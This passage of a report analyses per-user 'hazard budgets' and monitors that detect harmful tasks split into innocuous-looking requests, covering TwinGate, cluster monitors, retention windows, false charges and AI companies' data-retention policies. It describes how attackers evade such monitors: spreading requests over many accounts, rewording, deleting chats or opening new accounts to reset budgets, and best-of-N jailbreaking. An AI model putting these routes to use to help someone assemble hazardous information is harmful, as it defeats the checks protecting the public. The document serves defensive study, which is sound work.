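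Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that changes in vocabulary could spread one attack over neighbouring clusters, which broke the assumption that parts of the same attack stay close together, so the monitor now compares each request with several related clusters. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because attackers reused variants of the same trick even when they switched accounts.

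This monitor totals how suspicious requests are, whereas a budget has to total how much the answers help. Its clusters also represent topics rather than people, so it can stop a careless group of accounts but can't determine how many of the ten pieces any one person holds.

### TwinGate

A monitor that groups similar requests has trouble with tasks whose parts have little in common, like the oven temperature and the egg whites in a cake recipe. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise when such parts belong to the same task. Their system ignores accounts and addresses, on the grounds that attackers can easily spread requests across them. It judges each request only by its text and the stored history of all earlier requests.

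The system has two encoders, which are models that turn text into lists of numbers. One is an ordinary encoder that places texts with similar wording and meaning close together. The other has learned to place requests close together if they serve the same harmful goal. For each harmful request i in a batch of training examples, with encoding z_i, training minimises:

loss_i = −average over p of log[ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i · z_j / τ) ]

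The index p runs over the other requests that belong to the same harmful task, and j runs over all other requests in the batch. The product z_i · z_p is large when two encodings are similar, and τ sets how strongly training concentrates on the most similar encodings. The loss falls when the encodings of requests from one harmful task move closer together and away from all the others. Harmless requests appear only in the sum over j, so training pushes them away from harmful ones but never pulls them towards each other. Performance collapsed when the researchers tried a symmetric version of the training.

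The training data also includes the complete harmful request. In the cake example, "oven temperature" and "whipping egg whites" are far apart, but both are fairly close to "how do I bake a cake". Pulling each part towards the whole request brings the parts closer to each other.

TwinGate then decides on each new request as follows:

1. If the ordinary encoder finds a nearly identical earlier request, the new one gets the same decision.
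2. Otherwise, if the trained encoder finds an earlier request that seems to serve the same harmful goal, TwinGate blocks the new one.
3. Otherwise it allows the request.

The first rule protects harmless questions that many people ask, because the trained encoder might mistake the repetition for an attack. But it also applies one user's result to anyone who later asks in the same words. If a student has already received an answer, an attacker who uses the same wording gets it too. If TwinGate blocked the attacker first, it then blocks the student.

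Sun, Li and colleagues tested TwinGate on a collection of 3.62 million requests, using tasks that were not in its training data. The collection contains parts of 8,681 harmful tasks and 250,625 harmless ones, along with 603,842 unrelated harmless requests. The researchers kept a harmful task only if the answers to its parts combined into something harmful.

TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of the harmful tasks, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The first block came at request 2.65 on average, so an attacker had already received one or two answers. Requiring three related earlier requests before blocking, instead of one, lowered the share of tasks caught to 51% and delayed the first block to request 4.11 on average.

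TwinGate has no information about who is sending requests, but it did well in a live test, where it cut an automated attacker's success rate from 99% to 9%. Attackers who adapted their wording to the defence succeeded at most 18% of the time, even when they had a copy of the trained encoder.

The false-alarm figure is not very reassuring, because the researchers removed every harmless request that a safety filter flagged, which left few honest questions close to the dangerous topics in the test. A budget also needs more than one block per task. TwinGate doesn't record which answers reached whom, so it can't distinguish one person who has received nine pieces from nine people who have received one each.

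### When ordinary users look coordinated

Honest people often ask related questions at the same time. Hundreds of students ask about the same homework problem before a deadline, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier. A monitor can identify accounts as working together only if they look more coordinated than any group of honest users active that week.

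Khilar studied people who copy a model by collecting its answers, which takes far more requests than a decomposed task and should therefore be easier to detect. In tests on 17 weeks of real chat logs not used to design it, a monitor detected simple campaigns of 50 accounts in 86% to 100% of weeks. But those accounts made up 14% to 50% of all monitored accounts. When the share was 2.5% or less, no detector was sensitive enough while also keeping false alarms low enough. In a separate test, honest users who ran a standard set of maths problems from 3 or 10 accounts set off the monitor in about 80% of weeks.

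If honest groups behave exactly like the attackers in a share π of weeks, and the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, any such monitor can catch the attackers at most α/π of the time. For example, if honest groups behave like the attackers in 10% of weeks and the false-alarm limit is 1%, the monitor can catch the attackers at most 10% of the time.

### The same traffic with different owners

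Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit. Suppose three new accounts each ask for one part of a three-part harmful task. In one case, all three belong to the same person, who combines the answers privately. In the other, they belong to three strangers who never meet. The service receives the same requests from the same accounts at the same times in both cases, so any rule makes the same decisions. Answering all three requests lets the attacker succeed in the first case, while refusing one turns away an innocent user in the second.

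To find out who shares answers elsewhere, the service would need information beyond the requests, such as proof that two accounts have the same owner. More computing power doesn't help, because a better classifier, a draft answer or a summary of the history adds no such information if the service derives it from the same requests.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues also tested adapted versions of TwinGate and of a cluster-based monitor like the one by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues. They counted a defence as usable only if it blocked at most 1% of matched benign requests (honest users' requests for the same pieces the attacker needs) and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. Neither defence blocked anything at the settings that met both conditions.

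A repaired version of TwinGate's encoder distinguished requests for the dangerous pieces from unrelated traffic with an AUC of 0.78, but scored 0.50, no better than chance, at distinguishing the attacker's requests from honest ones for the same pieces. The test may be harsher than a real deployment, because the researchers had not retrained TwinGate on their programming tasks and ran the cluster-based monitor with a small language model. Still, Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao worked on both TwinGate and the later study, so the poor result doesn't come from a rival group.

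### What it costs to block without knowing who is asking

If the service can't tell the attacker's request from honest ones, it can only protect a task by refusing honest people as well. Sun, Zhao and colleagues work out exactly how many, for an attacker who asks for each piece once:

attack success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the average number of matched benign requests the service blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task.

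The paper's simplest case has 91 harmful tasks split into 365 pieces. Each piece has one request from an attacker and one from an honest user, and the two look alike. The service can stop a task by withholding one of its pieces, but it must then refuse both requests for that piece. Reducing attack success to zero therefore means refusing 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 24.93%, so D is 91.

Between these extremes, the service has to block more honest requests to stop more attacks. If it blocks 45.5 honest requests on average, half the attacks succeed. If it may block only 1% of the 365, B is 3.65 and 96% of attacks still succeed. Refusing only one of the two similar requests at random doesn't improve this trade-off, because the service refuses the honest person as often as the attacker.

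When some pieces are more popular than others, the service should withhold the piece of each task that the fewest honest people want. D is then the total number of honest requests for the withheld pieces. For the 11,393 honest requests that Sun, Zhao and colleagues collected, D is 1,998, so stopping every attack means refusing 17.54% of the honest requests.

If honest and hostile requests all come from new, indistinguishable accounts, the best policy is to refuse everyone the same piece of information. A service with no memory can do this too, so keeping a complete history doesn't help.

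These refusals may be acceptable for the most dangerous tasks. If only one request in 1,000 concerns any of the pieces, refusing a quarter of those affects 0.025% of all traffic. But the refusals fall on people who work in or study these subjects, and a service that refused a quarter of their relevant questions wouldn't be much use to them.

The defence refuses far fewer honest requests when honest users return. Suppose the same hospital has asked about a drug interaction many times, while the attacker always uses a new account. The service can refuse the first such request from any unfamiliar account and allow such requests once the account is familiar. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested, this stopped every attack while refusing about 0.80% of matched benign requests. That is roughly one refusal for each of the 91 tasks, out of 11,393 honest requests.

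Real traffic would include both familiar and unfamiliar users. In simulations with a random mix of the two and refusals of honest users limited to 1%, the median attack success rate was 80%, with most results between 36% and 91%. The defense loses its advantage if attackers can keep retrying, because they eventually find a request or an identity that gets through.

### What is left of a per-user budget

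Sun, Zhao and colleagues also tried out an ideal ledger that always knows exactly which pieces an answer contains. The results depended entirely on whose answers it added together:

| The ledger adds up answers for | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| each recognisable account, when the attacker uses a new one every time | 100% | 0% |
| all users together | 0% | 22.34% |
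| each group that really shares its answers | 0% | 0% |

The last row requires knowledge that no service has, but it shows what reliable linkage would achieve. The service could give each group every piece except the one that completes the task, without any honest user noticing.

Imperfect linkage weakens the guarantee predictably. If each key has a budget of B pieces and a coalition can use at most m keys, the coalition can get at most m × B pieces. In the ten-piece task, a cap of 3 is enough if nobody can have more than three accounts. The cap has to fall to 2 with four accounts and to 1 with five. If a person can have ten accounts, even a cap of 1 fails, and the service has to refuse some of the pieces to everyone.

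The budget therefore guarantees something about a person only if the service can limit m, though the service doesn't have to know who anyone is. Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest costly identities, payment and privacy-protecting credentials as possible ways to restore the missing link. Charging for accounts doesn't cap their number, but it makes the attack more expensive. If each account costs $20 and is capped at 3 pieces, an attacker needs four accounts to get all ten, at a total cost of $80. That might deter a casual attacker, but probably not a criminal group.

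Without a limit on m, the budget applies only to each account. The service can still catch careless attackers by comparing what different accounts ask, but it can't guarantee that nobody will exceed the cap.

The two approaches work better together. In one of Khilar's tests, the monitor started with 30% of the accounts in a campaign and found 96% to 100% of them by looking for others whose questions moved in the same direction. These figures are optimistic because the test used thresholds that a real service couldn't set in advance and assumed the campaign's size was known. But they suggest that a few reliable links between accounts, perhaps from a shared payment card, could help a service find many of the other accounts in a campaign.

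Even a passport check at sign-up wouldn't stop people from getting around a cumulative limit, because it identifies individuals but not the groups that share answers. If each person has one account and can get at most two of ten pieces of information, five friends can still collect all ten by sharing.

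## What happens to a budget when the record is deleted

A service can count only the answers it still has on record. If it deletes each record after 30 days, a user who has used the whole budget gets it back a month later, even if no one intended it to reset. The budget then limits how much a user can get in any 30-day period rather than in total.

### From a total to a rate

Let B be the budget and W the retention window in days, so that the service never lets a user spend more than B within any W days. A user who spends B at once has to wait W days for those charges to expire before spending B again. Over T days, the user can get at most

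B × ⌈T / W⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. In the ten-piece task with B = 3 and W = 30, the user gets three pieces on day 0, three on day 30, three on day 60 and the tenth on day 90. Over a year, the same limit allows 39 pieces.

Cutting B to 1 delays the tenth piece to day 270. Keeping B at 3 and extending W to a year delays it to day 1,095. The delay gives the service more time to notice the user in other ways, and some people will give up, but it doesn't stop anyone who is prepared to wait.

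Clearing every user's total on a fixed date, such as the first of the month, is worse. A user can then spend one budget just before the reset and another just after it, getting six pieces in two days and all ten after 61 days. To prevent this, the service must give each charge its own expiry date.

Researchers who publish statistics from endless data streams deliberately use the sliding window, an approach they call w-event privacy. *Dual Utilization of Perturbation for Stream Data Publication under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that ε is the total budget available in any window of w time steps. *Re-DPoctor* (2017), which applies the idea to daily health data, notes that any budget that falls out of the window can be reused.

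This guarantee covers only differences that fit inside one window. A seven-day window protects someone who had flu for a week, but not someone with a chronic illness that shows up in the data every day for years. A hazard budget with a window has the same gap. It can stop a project that must be finished within W days, but it only slows down one that can take longer.

The window needs little storage or computation. In *Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (2026), each user has a queue of past charges whose length equals the longest window. Adding up the whole queue at every step takes longer as the window grows, but the service can keep a running sum instead, adding the newest entry and subtracting the one that drops out. At one byte per day, a 30-day queue takes up 30 bytes per user.

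### Gradual decay

Instead of dropping each charge after W days, the service can let the total shrink gradually. With a half-life of h days, a total of S falls to S × 2^(−t/h) after t days without a new charge. A user at the cap then regains budget at a rate of

B × ln 2 / h

per day, which is also the fastest rate the user can keep up indefinitely. For B = 3 and h = 30, that is 0.069 pieces a day, or about 2.1 every 30 days.

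The formula assumes that charges can be arbitrarily small. If each piece adds a whole 1, the user has to wait until the total has dropped from 3 to 2, which takes 17.5 days, so the real rate is about 1.7 pieces every 30 days. The two rules compare as follows:

| | Window of 30 days | Half-life of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces available on day 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Next pieces | three on day 30 | one on day 18 |
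| Tenth piece | day 90 | day 123 |
| Most pieces in a year | 39 | 23 |
| What the service stores | every charge with its date | one number and the date of its last update |

Decay looks stricter than the window here mainly because, with a 30-day half-life, half of each charge still counts when the window would have dropped it entirely. If the service shortens the half-life to 20.8 days, the formula gives the same long-run rate as the window, three pieces every 30 days, and the user gets the tenth piece around day 85.

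Decay needs less storage than the window and never restores the whole budget on one day. But a balance of 1.2 pieces is harder to explain to a user. Decay is also harder on people who need a lot at once. Someone who used three pieces in one afternoon can get three more a month later under the window, but only one under decay.

Andersson, Pagh and colleagues (2024) study a similar idea for privacy in *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration*. They let the protection of each entry weaken with age, so the privacy loss for an entry from d steps ago may be as high as ε × g(d), where g never decreases. They argue that data often becomes less sensitive over time. For example, a visit to a website a minute ago may reveal more than one last week.

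A hazard budget that expires needs a similar justification but usually lacks one, because the instructions a user has saved don't become less useful over time. Andersson and colleagues also warn that refreshing a privacy budget can multiply the worst-case loss by the number of refreshes, for example if the system keeps reusing old data.

### Apple's daily budget

In 2016, Apple announced that it would use differential privacy to collect statistics from its customers' devices, such as which emoji people type. A budget limited how much these reports could reveal about a person, and it renewed every day. Apple didn't publish the details, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues reverse-engineered the software to find them in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017).

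The computer adds noise to each item, with an ε of 1 or 2, and stores it. A separate table holds a balance for each type of data. Sending an item to Apple lowers the balance by one, and every 24 hours the software tops it up. For the four types of data that Apple first announced, the permitted loss per day was:

- new words: 2 items at ε = 2, or 4
- links into apps: 10 items at ε = 1, or 10
- emoji: 1 item at ε = 1, or 1
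- search hints: 1 item at ε = 1, or 1

That makes 16 a day, although the links didn't yet seem to work on the Mac, so the figure there was 6. An ε of 16 allows one person's data to make an output almost nine million times as likely, so even one day's limit guarantees very little privacy. After 30 days the permitted total is 480, and it keeps growing as long as the person takes part.

Unused balance also carried over, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days had a balance of 20. Carry-over would be a bad idea for a hazard budget. If an account gets three pieces every 30 days and goes unused until day 90, it has a balance of 12, enough for all ten pieces in one afternoon. With a sliding window, the user could still finish on day 90, but only over four visits starting on day 0, which gives the service more chances to notice.

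Tang and colleagues urged Apple to set a meaningful limit on privacy loss over the lifetime of a device as well as for each day. They examined software from 2016 and 2017, and Apple may have changed it since. They also pointed out that Apple attached no user identifiers to the reports. Apple may therefore be unable to tell which reports belong together, which might make the growing privacy loss less harmful in practice. Missing identifiers would not reduce the harm from hazardous AI answers, because the user who collects them knows which ones belong together.

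### Weekly budgets in browsers

W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft from the web's standards body, renews budgets more carefully. It is meant to tell advertisers how many people bought something after seeing an ad, without tracking anyone. The browser keeps a private list of the ads a person has seen. When the person buys something, the browser sends the shop an encrypted report, and an outside service sums many such reports and adds noise.

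For each shop, the browser keeps a separate budget for every week of stored ads. It deducts from the budget for the week in which the person saw the ad, not the week of the purchase. *Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024) introduces this design and illustrates it with a woman who buys running shoes in week 4. The shop has already used up its budget for week 1, so the browser leaves out the ad she saw then. It uses an ad from week 2 and deducts from that week's budget. It deducts nothing for week 3 because she saw no relevant ad that week.

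Each week has a new budget that covers only that week's ads, and the budget for week 1 is never renewed. An earlier proposal from Meta and Mozilla was more like Apple's system, with one budget per site that the operators would refresh at intervals such as a day.

*LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020), which describes a system for analysts to query LinkedIn's data, says that refreshing a budget is acceptable only if the operator also flushes and replaces the underlying data at similar intervals. The browser design avoids this problem by tying each budget to one week's data. A chat service can't do the same, because the user keeps the answers. In March, the ten pieces are the same as in February, and the user still has the three from February.

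Some hazardous information goes out of date, though most of chemistry does not. Details of a software flaw, for example, are much less useful once most people have installed the fix. A service could stop counting answers about the flaw against a user's limit at that point, instead of after a fixed number of days.

W3C calls its choice of a one-week refresh period "largely arbitrary". It would prefer the longest possible period, because a site can then have a larger budget at any one time without a higher overall rate of privacy loss. But with a longer period, a site can more easily use up its budget and get nothing until the next refresh.

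A hazard budget can't be enlarged in proportion to its window. Budgets of 1 piece per 10 days, 3 per 30 days and 10 per 100 days all allow the same long-run rate, but a user who needs ten pieces has to wait until day 90 under the first two and can get them all on day 0 under the third. The budget has to stay well below the number of pieces in the task, however long the window is.

Apple and the browser makers keep the budget on the user's device. Anyone with administrator rights could raise the balance on a Mac, and W3C warns that budgets may renew early if the device's clock jumps forward. This matters little when the budget protects the device's owner, who has no reason to cheat. But a hazard budget restricts the owner, so storing it where they can edit it would be pointless.

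All the major browser makers are helping to develop the draft, according to *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025), and it was under wide review in August 2026. The draft uses a weekly budget shared by all sites as a backstop, and *Big Bird* found that hostile websites could use it up, so that honest ones got empty reports. The draft has adopted the paper's remedy, a set of quotas tied to what the user does, so that an attacker can't use up the budget by setting up more websites.

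The same could happen to a company whose employees share one hazard budget. An angry employee, or a thief with a stolen password, could use it up with three questions. The rest of the staff would then lose access to answers that count against the budget, for a month if the window is 30 days or for good if the ledger is permanent.

### False charges in a permanent ledger

Waiting doesn't help an attacker if charges never expire, but then mistakes never expire either. Suppose the service wrongly adds 1 to an innocent user's total in 0.2% of sessions, which is close to the share of harmless requests that TwinGate blocked. After n sessions, the average number of false charges is m = 0.002n. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of reaching a cap of 3 is

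1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

| Sessions | Average false charges | Innocent users who reach 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 500 | 1 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 32% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 76% |

Someone who uses the service three times a day reaches 1,000 sessions in less than a year. An error rate that would look excellent in a test of single sessions therefore uses up the budget of about a third of regular users. Those users could still ask about train times, but the service would refuse any question it classified as hazardous, even when the classification was wrong.

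These users never asked for any of the pieces. A student who has legitimately received one piece reaches the cap after only two false charges, and 59% of such students would have at least two after 1,000 sessions.

In practice, the mistakes probably aren't independent, because they would fall mostly on nurses, chemists and security testers, whose ordinary questions resemble hazardous ones. Fewer than 32% of users might then reach the cap, but those who did would reach it sooner, and they are the people who most need the answers.

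Keeping a separate total for each harmful task helps a lot. If the false charges are spread evenly over 20 tasks, the average per task after 1,000 sessions is 0.1, and only about 0.3% of innocent users reach 3 on any of them. But a chemist's false charges would pile up on the chemistry tasks.

### Expiry, appeal and forgiveness

Expiry removes false charges without anyone having to find them, but it removes the correct ones too. For an innocent user with 1,000 sessions a year and an attacker who needs ten pieces, a cap of 3 works out as follows:

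| Window | Attacker gets the tenth piece | Innocent users who reach 3 in the first window |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | day 90 | 0.07% |
| 90 days | day 270 | 1.4% |
| 180 days | day 540 | 8% |
| 1 year | day 1,095 | 32% |
| no expiry | never | 32% after one year, 76% after two |

A 90-day window looks like a reasonable compromise for a moderately dangerous task. It delays the attacker by nine months, and the few innocent users who reach the cap get some of their budget back within 90 days. For a task that could kill thousands of people, a nine-month delay is probably not enough.

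Appeals can remove false charges while leaving correct ones in place. If reviewers caught 90% of the false charges, the average number per innocent user after 1,000 sessions would fall from 2 to 0.2, and the share of innocent users at the cap would fall from 32% to 0.1%. But most people would appeal only after a refusal. With a million regular users and charges that never expire, there could be over 300,000 appeals in the first year.

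A reviewer can also correct only mistakes about whether an answer contained one of the pieces, because reading the answer doesn't show them why the user wanted it.

Forgiveness means cancelling charges without deciding whether they were right. The service could cancel one charge for every 500 sessions, which matches the average rate of false charges. But a user could easily automate 3,500 harmless sessions, which would cancel seven charges and let the user obtain the seven pieces above the cap.

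Cancelling a fixed number of charges each year is safer. An innocent user with 1,000 sessions a year collects two false charges a year, so the service has to cancel at least two a year to keep up. At that rate, an attacker can get two extra pieces a year and needs three and a half years to go from three pieces to ten. Some innocent users will still hit the cap when they collect several false charges close together.

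As long as the service can't tell correct charges from false ones, it has to forgive charges at least as fast as it makes false ones, and attackers can collect pieces at that rate. A more accurate classifier lets the service keep charges for longer. If the error rate fell from 0.2% to 0.02%, forgiving one charge every five years would be enough, and the attacker would need 35 years.

### Deleting the text but keeping the total

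A service could delete the text of a conversation after 30 days and keep the total derived from it, such as "3 of 3", for years. Apple's software deleted items within about a day of sending them, and unsent items after two weeks, but kept the balance in a separate table. Similarly, under a W3C rule, when a website asks the browser to clear the site's data, the browser deletes the stored ads but keeps the budget records.

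Deleting the text but keeping the count preserves the limit and reveals far less than a transcript would, although "3 of 3" next to the name of a weapon is still a sensitive record. But without the text, nobody can check whether a query was correctly counted against the limit. An auditor cannot measure the service's error rate, and a user who appeals has no evidence.

The service also can't recalculate old totals. If it replaces its classifier with one that makes a tenth as many mistakes, new sessions benefit at once, but a regular user's total still includes the two false positives from last year. The service can leave them there, or it can reset everyone's total and let every attacker get three more pieces.

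Apple and the browser makers can do without the raw data more easily, because a fixed formula that anyone can check determines how much to deduct from a privacy budget. Deducting from a hazard budget requires a judgement about how much an answer helped someone, which has to be supported by evidence.

A service could keep only the text of answers that counted against a user's budget, and delete it once the period for appeal ends, say after 90 days. For a typical innocent user with 1,000 sessions, it would keep answers from about two sessions. The service would have to tell users about each deduction in time for them to dispute it, which would also show dishonest users what it counts.

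After the 90 days, the service could keep the date of each charge, the piece concerned and the classifier version. If a version later turned out to be wrong half the time, the service could cancel every charge made by that version. Some attackers would benefit, but everyone else's total would stay the same.

### Deleted chats, closed accounts and legal holds

If the service calculates the total from stored conversations, users can reset their budget by deleting the conversations that count toward it. The browser standard has to solve much the same problem, because a website could learn too much if clearing the browser's records gave it a new budget.

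Under the W3C draft, deleting data uses up a site's budget instead of refilling it. If someone clears a site's data but keeps their browsing history, the browser sets the site's budget to zero for every week the site could still ask about. If they clear the history too, the browser deletes the budget entries, because a list of zeroed budgets would show which sites they had visited. It then records only the time of the deletion and stops using ads from that week or any earlier one.

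When a user deletes their history, a chat service with a 30-day window could erase the text and the amounts counted against the budget, keep only the date of the deletion, and treat the budget as used up for the next 30 days. An attacker gains nothing by deleting, because the erased amounts would have expired by then anyway. An innocent user gets a real deletion, but for a month can't get answers that count against the budget. This doesn't work with a permanent ledger, because the budget would stay at zero forever. The service would instead have to keep the total after the deletion, if the law allows that.

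Some services offer temporary chats, which they don't save to the user's history. If these chats don't count towards the limit, users can avoid it by using them. To prevent this, the service can update the user's total as it sends each answer and still delete the text as promised. It then has to tell users that it keeps the total, and it has no text to check if they appeal. The lack of text is unfortunate because people may well choose temporary chats for questions that are embarrassing but innocent.

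A user who closes an account and opens a new one also gets a new budget, unless the service stores the old total under an identifier that outlasts the account, such as a scrambled form of the phone number or payment card number. If the budget covers only the last 30 days, the service can delete this record 30 days after the last deduction from the budget, but if the total is permanent, it has to keep records on former customers indefinitely.

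A legal hold has the opposite effect. It requires a company to keep records it would otherwise delete, usually for a court case. If the service counts every charge it still has in storage, budgets stop refilling on the day the hold begins. Someone who received three pieces in January would still be at the cap in June, for reasons unrelated to them. When the hold ended and the service deleted the backlog, all the old charges would disappear at once.

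The service can avoid this by ignoring charges past their expiry date, even if the text still exists. It also needs a way to correct mistakes during a hold, when it may not be allowed to erase anything. It can do this as an accountant would, by leaving the wrong charge in the ledger and adding an entry that cancels it.

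## What AI services keep today

The big AI companies already store most conversations for at least a few weeks, to run their products and to catch abuse. How long a company keeps them depends on the product, the contract and, at Anthropic since June 2026, the model. To enforce a cumulative limit, a company would have to use these stored conversations or start keeping new records.

### Retention periods

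AI services usually keep a saved chat until the user deletes it, then erase their own copy within 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gave this 30-day period in July 2026 for Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*, which compares four companies' policies, gives the same period for ChatGPT. For business use, OpenAI's periods are in its developer documentation and Anthropic's are in its *Covered Models*.

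| Product | Usual period | What the company may keep longer | Who may read it | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer chat | up to 30 days after deletion | flagged chats for 2 years and their risk scores for 7; training copies for 5 years | selected staff | July 2026 |
| Claude, incognito chat | about 30 days | flagged chats | staff, in safety cases | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT, consumer chat | up to 30 days after deletion | de-identified text; data needed for legal or security reasons | reviewers, for some chats | November 2026 |
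| ChatGPT, temporary chat | about 30 days | data needed for legal or security reasons | reviewers, to check for abuse | November 2026 |
| Google Gemini, activity saving off | up to 72 hours | chats that a person has reviewed, for up to 3 years | reviewers, for some chats | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, developer interface | up to 30 days | data needed for legal reasons or to prevent harm | OpenAI reviewers | November 2026 |
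| OpenAI, zero data retention | none | images that may show child abuse | reviewers, for those images only | November 2026 |
| Claude Mythos and Fable, business use | at least 30 days | data under safety investigation or legal hold | approved reviewers, for flagged text | November 2026 |

Microsoft also has people review some conversations with its assistant, Copilot. Users can't opt out completely, because Microsoft wants to be able to investigate suspected violations of its rules.

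The longest retention periods in the table are mostly of little use for a ledger. Google disconnects Gemini chats from the user's account before reviewers see them, so the chats it keeps for three years can't count towards anyone's limit. Anthropic also de-identifies the copies of Claude chats that it keeps for five years for training.

Anthropic's risk scores are more promising. The company keeps the text of a flagged consumer chat for up to two years and the scores for up to seven, so it may have only the scores for the final five years. A permanent budget would need roughly this kind of record. But Anthropic keeps these scores only for chats its automated systems flag as violations, and someone who collects ten harmless-looking pieces of information may never have a chat flagged.

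ChatGPT and Claude keep temporary chats for about as long as deleted ones, so a cumulative limit could still count them. Gemini keeps them for only 72 hours. If Google enforced a limit of three pieces using those chats alone, a user could get three every 72 hours and have the tenth on day 9.

### OpenAI's options for developers

Businesses mostly use the models through a developer interface, which lets their own programs send requests. By default, OpenAI logs this traffic for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. The logs may include prompts, answers and classifier outputs, which are all the data required to keep a 30-day ledger and check disputed entries against the original text.

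Approved customers can keep their content out of these logs in two ways. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes the content but lets the customer keep using features that store data, such as saved conversations. Zero data retention also switches off storage in the main text interfaces. Neither covers images that may show child abuse, because OpenAI must by law report them.

Both options exclude "customer content", but OpenAI's documentation lists classifier outputs separately, as metadata derived from that content. The wording therefore seems to allow OpenAI to store a score or running total even under zero data retention, although it would have no transcripts to check those records against. OpenAI also said in August 2026 that its safety systems already give it a limited signal about the type of risky activity.

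OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention. As of November 2026, it reserves the right to make a model ineligible for specific customers, after notifying them in writing. It then has two settings:

- Private Retention stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. Nobody reads it unless the law requires human review.
- Safety Retention lets OpenAI keep and read content that its classifiers flag, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

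The advance notice is fair to a company with one rogue employee, but it also warns a company that is itself the problem.

Neither setting necessarily produces a complete record. Safety Retention adds only flagged content. OpenAI mentions flagged content and a sample of requests when describing how Private Retention works for one of its newer interfaces. A service can't count a user's requests from a sample, though it can sometimes see a pattern. If it kept one request in ten and a user sought ten pieces of information in separate requests, it would on average have a record of one.

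### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced that the company would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. The rule first covered Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with additional safeguards, which was open to everyone. It also applies to later models that Anthropic designates as similarly capable, and by 9 November 2026 it covered six models.

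The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept for safety purposes. It affected businesses with zero-retention contracts, whether they bought access directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud services. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned clients that the rule overrode agreements they had negotiated and offered no opt-out. Customers who wanted to keep zero retention had to stay with older Claude models.

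Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its examples were state-sponsored espionage, campaigns that steal data and demand a ransom, and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one will work.

Detecting these examples requires keeping queries for different lengths of time. Hundreds of versions of one prompt can arrive within an hour, so a service could catch them by storing queries briefly, much as Blacklight caught near-identical pictures. Espionage can go on for weeks or months. Anthropic doesn't explain in its article why it chose 30 days rather than 7 or 90.

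The first version of the rule came with these access controls:

- Employees could see a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm, or if the customer asked in writing.
- Only a small group of approved reviewers could look, using software that prevented them from copying, exporting or downloading anything.
- A tamper-proof log recorded every access, and reviewers couldn't change or suppress it.
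- Eligible customers could add their own encryption keys and receive a log of who had accessed their data.

Anthropic promised to delete the data automatically after 30 days, except in rare cases where it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

By late July, Anthropic had retitled the article *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and loosened some of this wording. "Potential serious harm" had become "potential harm", and the sentence about preventing copies was gone. The exception to deletion had applied to data in a safety investigation, but now it covered anything the automated safety systems had flagged. An automated flag requires much less than an investigation, so the new wording lets Anthropic keep more data. However, Anthropic's list of covered models still mentioned a safety investigation in November, so customers had two versions of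 the exception.

The June and July versions of the article linked to a technical white paper on the threats and the privacy controls. Anthropic had removed the link by October. Anthropic still says in the article that it tests its security programme regularly, but without the white paper, the article gives customers little to check that claim against.

Anthropic and Amazon also described the location of the data differently. Anthropic's article said that Amazon customers' retained data would stay in their own environment in AWS, Amazon's cloud. In *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, forum user TomAnthony quoted an Amazon announcement that the data would leave "AWS's data and security boundary". For a bank that has promised its clients to keep their records inside one cloud, the location of the data matters more than the 30-day retention period.

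The rule also leaves gaps in what a ledger could cover. Customers who buy directly from Anthropic turn on retention separately for each workspace, a subdivision of their account, and workspaces that use only older models can keep zero retention. If an employee gets three pieces from Fable in one workspace and four from an older model in a zero-retention workspace, a ledger built from the retained text would include only the three from Fable.

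### Customers' objections and the change of course

The day after the announcement, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new terms. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, the concern was that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years and its investigators could end up reading a rival's confidential data.

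Developers had similar worries. In *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one developer replied to lebovic that Anthropic had promised deletion after 30 days only "in almost all cases". The commenter also noted that for anyone who uses Claude as a coding agent, "all traffic" can mean their entire codebase.

Anthropic later acknowledged that banks, hospitals and law firms had more practical problems. If a company adds another firm that stores its data, it may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Some documents, such as privileged legal material and drug-safety reports, may be read only by people the company has cleared, which would not include Anthropic's reviewers.

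In an August risk report quoted by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic called its data retention rule essential but said it posed real risks to the business, especially if competitors didn't follow. About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention and look for patterns with a new system called Private Safety Processing.

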